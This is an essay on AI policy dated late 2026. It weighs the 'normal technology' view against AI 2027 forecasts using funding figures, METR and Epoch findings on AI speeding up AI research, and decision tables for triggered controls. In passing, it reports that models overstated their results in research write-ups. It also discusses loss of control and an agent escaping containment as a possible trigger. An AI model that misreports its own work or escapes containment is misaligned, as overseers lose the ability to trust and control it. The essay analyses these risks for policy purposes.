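In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called governments' efforts on resilience "underwhelming" and blamed the number of people who can block a federal decision and how easy it is to burden AI companies instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up mentions a letter in which members of the House urged the government to coordinate better on cyber risks, and notes that so far it was only a letter. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent another letter asking the administration to require independent testing of models and use AI more for defence, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Their letter combined proposals from both camps, so disagreement about what AI is was not the obstacle.

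The first part of their explanation, an excess of veto points, can explain why a government fails to start a programme, but not why a president would propose cutting an existing one. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, an October commentary from Federal News Network, argues that the government has to rebuild its expertise. America's weak capacity is partly its leaders' choice, and a simpler legislative process could have let them cut CISA faster.

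Restricting access to AI also takes public money, and Congress is more likely to provide it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips bound for China and on many other goods, received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS bill summary and highlights*. The committee's fiscal 2027 bill would raise that by 76%, to $414.2 million, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Both summaries give the purpose as keeping sensitive or valuable technology from foreign adversaries.

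One reason may be that a single agency does the work, against an opponent that both parties fear. Resilience needs thousands of organisations to act, and many of them will never see the benefit. A hospital that spends $200,000 on security and isn't attacked can't tell whether the money made any difference. Hospitals also bear only part of the damage from an attack, since patients lose their privacy and neighbouring hospitals have to take the ambulances. Each hospital therefore has too little reason to pay for security, which is why economists usually want governments to fund this sort of protection.

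The second part of the explanation is more convincing. The White House accord has AI companies hire and pay their own auditors, so it adds very little to the federal budget. Protecting every small water utility would need a large appropriation, which would compete with roads, schools and tax cuts. A politician who wants to respond to a frightening incident will find it much easier to make OpenAI pay for something. That would be fair, since OpenAI caused the Hugging Face incident, but it wouldn't protect the water utility. A tax on AI companies could fund such defences and would place the burden where politicians find it easiest to place, but Congress would still have to pass a law.

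### Money for safety and money for the race

The warning that AI could escape human control has clearly raised some money for safety. Britain launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quoted the government as calling alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". By February 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the fund had grown to over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of around £450,000 per project.

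Ministers soon gave a more ordinary reason for the same fund. In the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister said that people must trust AI before the country can benefit fully from it, and that alignment research addresses this directly. It mentions faster medical scans and new jobs as well as the danger of losing control. The ordinary reason probably makes the fund more secure, because a future minister who dismisses talk of superintelligence would still have a reason to keep it.

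OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. The money goes to outside researchers because, according to OpenAI, independent teams need to test different approaches. But the institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models before release, so it would be unwise to let the companies' share grow much.

In the United States, supporters of AI safety spending have justified it by pointing to competition with other countries. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (April 2026), members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's work on AI, including interpretability, testing and evaluation. They called this work critical to keeping the country's "edge" in the technology. Interpretability is among the discontinuity camp's top priorities, but the members defended it on grounds of national competitiveness.

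Governments have nevertheless committed far more to building and using AI than to making it safe. Britain's 2025 spending plan set aside £2 billion for AI, of which the AI Security Institute was to get £240 million. The plan also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and a twentyfold increase in computing power for researchers (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). By July 2026, U.S. federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, about 500 times the annual budget of the American testing centre (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Kratsios said that overall federal funding for research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

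Most of this can't fairly be blamed on the discontinuity description. Backing domestic companies is ordinary industrial policy, and governments did the same for steel and aircraft. The Genesis Mission applies AI in laboratories, which is much closer to Narayanan's advice that policymakers promote diffusion. A minister who believes AI is no more unusual than the internet could fund both programmes.

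The suspicion is more plausible for private investment. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the previous year. The Alignment Project's £27 million would cover little more than a day of that spending, though some of it goes to safety research. A company that warns of superintelligence is also telling investors how valuable its product might become. But investors also saw fast-growing sales, and they can expect large profits from AI without believing that it will improve itself, so nobody can say how much of the money came from that message.

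Britain's budgets offer a rough test of whether alarm about AI shifts money towards safety or only increases spending on the AI race. In 2025, the institute was to receive 12% of the £2 billion plan. In the October 2026 package, which Reuters put at around £600 million, it received about 20%, and biosecurity and cyber defence received nearly half. The two packages cover different things, so the percentages are only loosely comparable. But in 2025 Britain promised its Sovereign AI Unit up to twice the institute's budget, and in the 2026 package the Sovereign AI Fund got £60 million, half as much as the institute.

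## Which description fits the evidence, and what each mistake would cost

Budgets and laws depend on what officials expect AI to become, and the two camps expect much the same of the next few years. In July 2025, members of both met at a workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and found none. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor were still explaining why a middle ground with AI 2027 was hard to find. But in November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who helped write AI 2027. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

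### What the two camps agree on

The agreement depends on the idea of strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans at almost everything. Both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, each time AI takes over a task, people can move to another one, and some step that AI can't yet do will hold up the rest. Both also accept that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within a decade, nothing about it would be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The camps therefore mainly disagree about how long AI will remain ordinary.

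They also agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expected early 2029 to look much like 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. The title "AI 2027" makes strong AGI sound closer than any of the three expected, so it misleads in much the same way as the word "normal".

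Asterisk's joint essay recommends that developers disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors evaluate models during and after training, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. It also recommends that governments have their own experts and that nobody let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The state transparency laws already require a small part of this. Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. This was a noticeable change of emphasis from two months earlier, when they had written that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. A legislator can support all these recommendations without a view on when strong AGI will arrive.

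### Whether the real world slows AI down

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to learn real jobs partly by doing them, which takes time, so they don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to go through this loop separately in each industry.

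The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing, and that developers can reduce that need. This is a good argument against any fixed limit, but it is less useful for predicting timing. The comparison also leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how the physical world works.

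The two camps also measure adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this mostly happened without hospitals' involvement. Hours of use are the better guide to productivity, but the number of people relying on AI may matter more for safety, since a single conversation can lead to a bad decision.

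In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan distinguished self-improving AI from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argued that none of these implies any of the others. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only tried many small adjustments and kept the ones that worked, a process developers automated long ago. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would be a different achievement. Even if AI did that, a new drug would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years.

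The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to find ways around such obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. That is speculative, but clinical trials, like slow adoption, delay AI's benefits and not its misuse. A note to the joint essay quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as admitting that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself.

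### Evidence of rapid change

The best-known measure of AI's progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

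The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That is a reason to discount some of the earlier growth, but all the growth since March 2025 has been in the harder range.

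AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. A year earlier, both camps had predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". That forecast has already failed for mathematics, more than two years early, although people presumably still chose the problems.

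In July, Narayanan told his audience that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, with possible exceptions in narrow areas. Four months later, that claim is hard to maintain for mathematics. His more general claim, that AI is much stronger at tasks whose results a computer can check, has held up better, because mathematical proofs are about as checkable as any work.

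The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from inside Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The report adds that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models judge how far AI had automated them. The estimate deserves some scepticism because Anthropic used its own product to assess that product. But if Anthropic applied the same standard in both months, generous ratings wouldn't explain the rise.

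METR then spent months examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra works at METR but not on this project. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

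Doubling the rate of progress takes far more than twice the research effort, and Cotra works out roughly how much. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Methods must then improve three times as fast to double the total:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3\right) = 2$$

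Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times the work. Cotra puts the initial multiple at between four and nine. It has probably risen to about ten, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

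Each camp can find support in this calculation. If ten times the work yields only twice the progress, the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted are real. But progress still doubled, and both camps had expected that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but "not dramatically so".

### Evidence of gradual change

AI is still poor at some of the work that self-improvement would require. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs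 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and Kapoor said he wasn't surprised.

Long time horizons may not carry over to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because company tasks are messier than test tasks, but a gap that large is a reason to be cautious about reading "27 hours" as a description of what AI can do in an office.

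Reliability has also lagged. Narayanan's team measured models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most tests give the same 70% accuracy score to an agent that always succeeds at the same seven tasks in ten and to one that fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A company could safely give the first agent those seven tasks, but the second is nearly useless without supervision.

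The economy still looks ordinary. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put American unemployment at 4.0%. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but that figure measures spending on AI, not the results of using it.

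### Why the evidence has not settled the dispute

Each camp focuses on the evidence that its own theory makes important. Narayanan and Kapoor look at jobs, productivity and reliability, while the AI Futures Project looks at research inside AI companies. Neither set of evidence refutes the other. An official can't dismiss AI 2027's forecasters by citing the 4.0% unemployment figure, because they agreed in the joint essay that people would still do most jobs in early 2029.

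The same event can support both sides. In May 2026, Google said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

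In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts in spring 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters said that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, though AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections. Their forecast was least accurate on how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. But by November, Mowshowitz estimated that METR's finding put this acceleration several months ahead of the scenario.

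On this evidence, the ordinary-technology description fits the American economy of late 2026 well but AI companies' own research badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found clear acceleration since 2024 but warned that it may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It is harder to judge how far the acceleration will spread. It could continue if AI research depends mostly on checkable work, but if that research depends on choosing good questions, the failures in Epoch's and METR's tests matter more.

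### The costs of being wrong

A government has to choose rules before anyone knows which camp is right. Suppose it can impose strict controls, such as licences for frontier models, or do without them. The table uses invented numbers to show how much better or worse off society would be with the controls than without them.

| | AI proves ordinary | AI does not prove ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | −10 | +200 |
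| No strict controls | 0 | 0 |

If AI proves ordinary, the controls cost 10 in delayed products and lost research. If it doesn't, they save 200. Let *p* be the probability that AI does not prove ordinary. The controls are worth having when

$$200p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{10}{210} \approx 4.8\%$$

In this example, going without necessary controls is twenty times as bad as imposing needless ones, so a small chance of a discontinuity is enough to justify controls.

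Narayanan and Kapoor would say that 10 far understates the harm, since such controls would also concentrate power. If the harm is 60 instead, the threshold becomes 60/260, or about 23%. Someone who puts *p* at 10% should therefore support the first set of controls and oppose the second.

They would also question the 200. If determined states and criminals could get around the controls within months, the controls might save only 100, and the threshold would rise to 60/160, or 37.5%. The other camp could answer that human extinction would be much worse than 200, and at 20,000 the threshold falls to 0.3%. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited harm because it would also prevent all future lives. Once that number is large enough, it outweighs everything else in the calculation, and any restriction with some chance of helping seems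 justified.

Much of the policy disagreement is therefore about what controls would do rather than how likely a discontinuity is. Researchers can study some of the likely effects of controls now, for example by examining whether licensing has concentrated other industries or how long open-weight models take to match frontier models.

### Whether to use a probability at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that any number for *p* lacks a sound basis, and they note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Even a precise question can produce a misleading answer. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam performance, which is weak evidence of whether AI could do people's jobs.

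The objection is right about the quality of the estimates, but a government that refuses to make one still has to choose. If it goes without the cheaper controls in the example, it acts as if *p* were below 4.8%. If it imposes the costlier ones, it acts as if *p* were above 23%. Every option amounts to acting on some assumption about *p*, so this reply doesn't favour strict rules. It does mean that officials who reject probabilities should still explain whether they think the risk is above or below the relevant threshold.

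Policy decisions need less precise probability estimates than Narayanan and Kapoor's objection implies. If informed estimates ran from 10% to 80%, the spread wouldn't matter for a policy with a threshold of 4.8%, because every estimate would be above it. For a policy with a threshold of 23%, the estimates would fall on both sides, and the decision would depend on which forecaster the minister trusted. The objection applies fully in cases like the second.

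"No regret" policies avoid the problem. Suppose that audits and incident reporting have a net benefit of 3 if AI proves ordinary and 40 if it doesn't. They are then worth adopting whatever the value of *p*. Most of the measures both camps recommend are of this kind, which is the best reason to adopt them first. But 40 is much less than 200, so a government that did only what both camps agreed on would still face most of the danger if AI proved extraordinary.

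### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A legislature could reduce that danger by passing stricter rules now that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Suppose the event would occur in time in 70% of the futures where AI does not prove ordinary, and would occur as a false alarm in 10% of the futures where it does. The average loss from the stricter rules would then fall from 60 to 6, and the average saving would fall from 200 to 140.

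| Policy | AI proves ordinary | AI does not prove ordinary | Worth having if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls with few side effects | −10 | +200 | 4.8% |
| Strict controls that concentrate power | −60 | +200 | 23% |
| The same controls, only after a trigger | −6 | +140 | 4.1% |

Imposing the costlier controls at once would save 60 more than waiting if AI isn't ordinary, but lose 54 more if it is, so it makes sense only for someone who puts *p* above about 47%. A trigger should therefore appeal to people who disagree widely about the future. But the triggering event has to be more likely in one future than in the other. If it were equally likely in both, the threshold would go back up to 23%.

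Anthropic's safety policy already includes a trigger, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's work is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company already has.

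A public trigger would need to avoid several of this one's weaknesses. The company wrote the threshold, decides when it has been met, and controls how much of the evidence others can see. The measurement is also too imprecise, because an estimated speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times can't show whether the true figure has passed 2. A law could use several signals, such as a sustained speed-up confirmed by an outside evaluator, a model that matches human researchers in a test like Epoch's, or an agent that escapes containment that had passed an official inspection. The law should also specify which rules follow, who decides, and when the rules lapse if the alarm was false.

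The evaluator would need access to unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The steady acceleration appears only when the internal models are included, so a trigger based on public releases might have missed it. Both camps agree in Asterisk's joint essay that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it, so both have reason to want this access.

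Congress would also have to pass the stricter rules before the trigger was met. If it waited for the trigger and then debated for a year, METR's time horizon would grow at its present rate from 27 hours to around 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.
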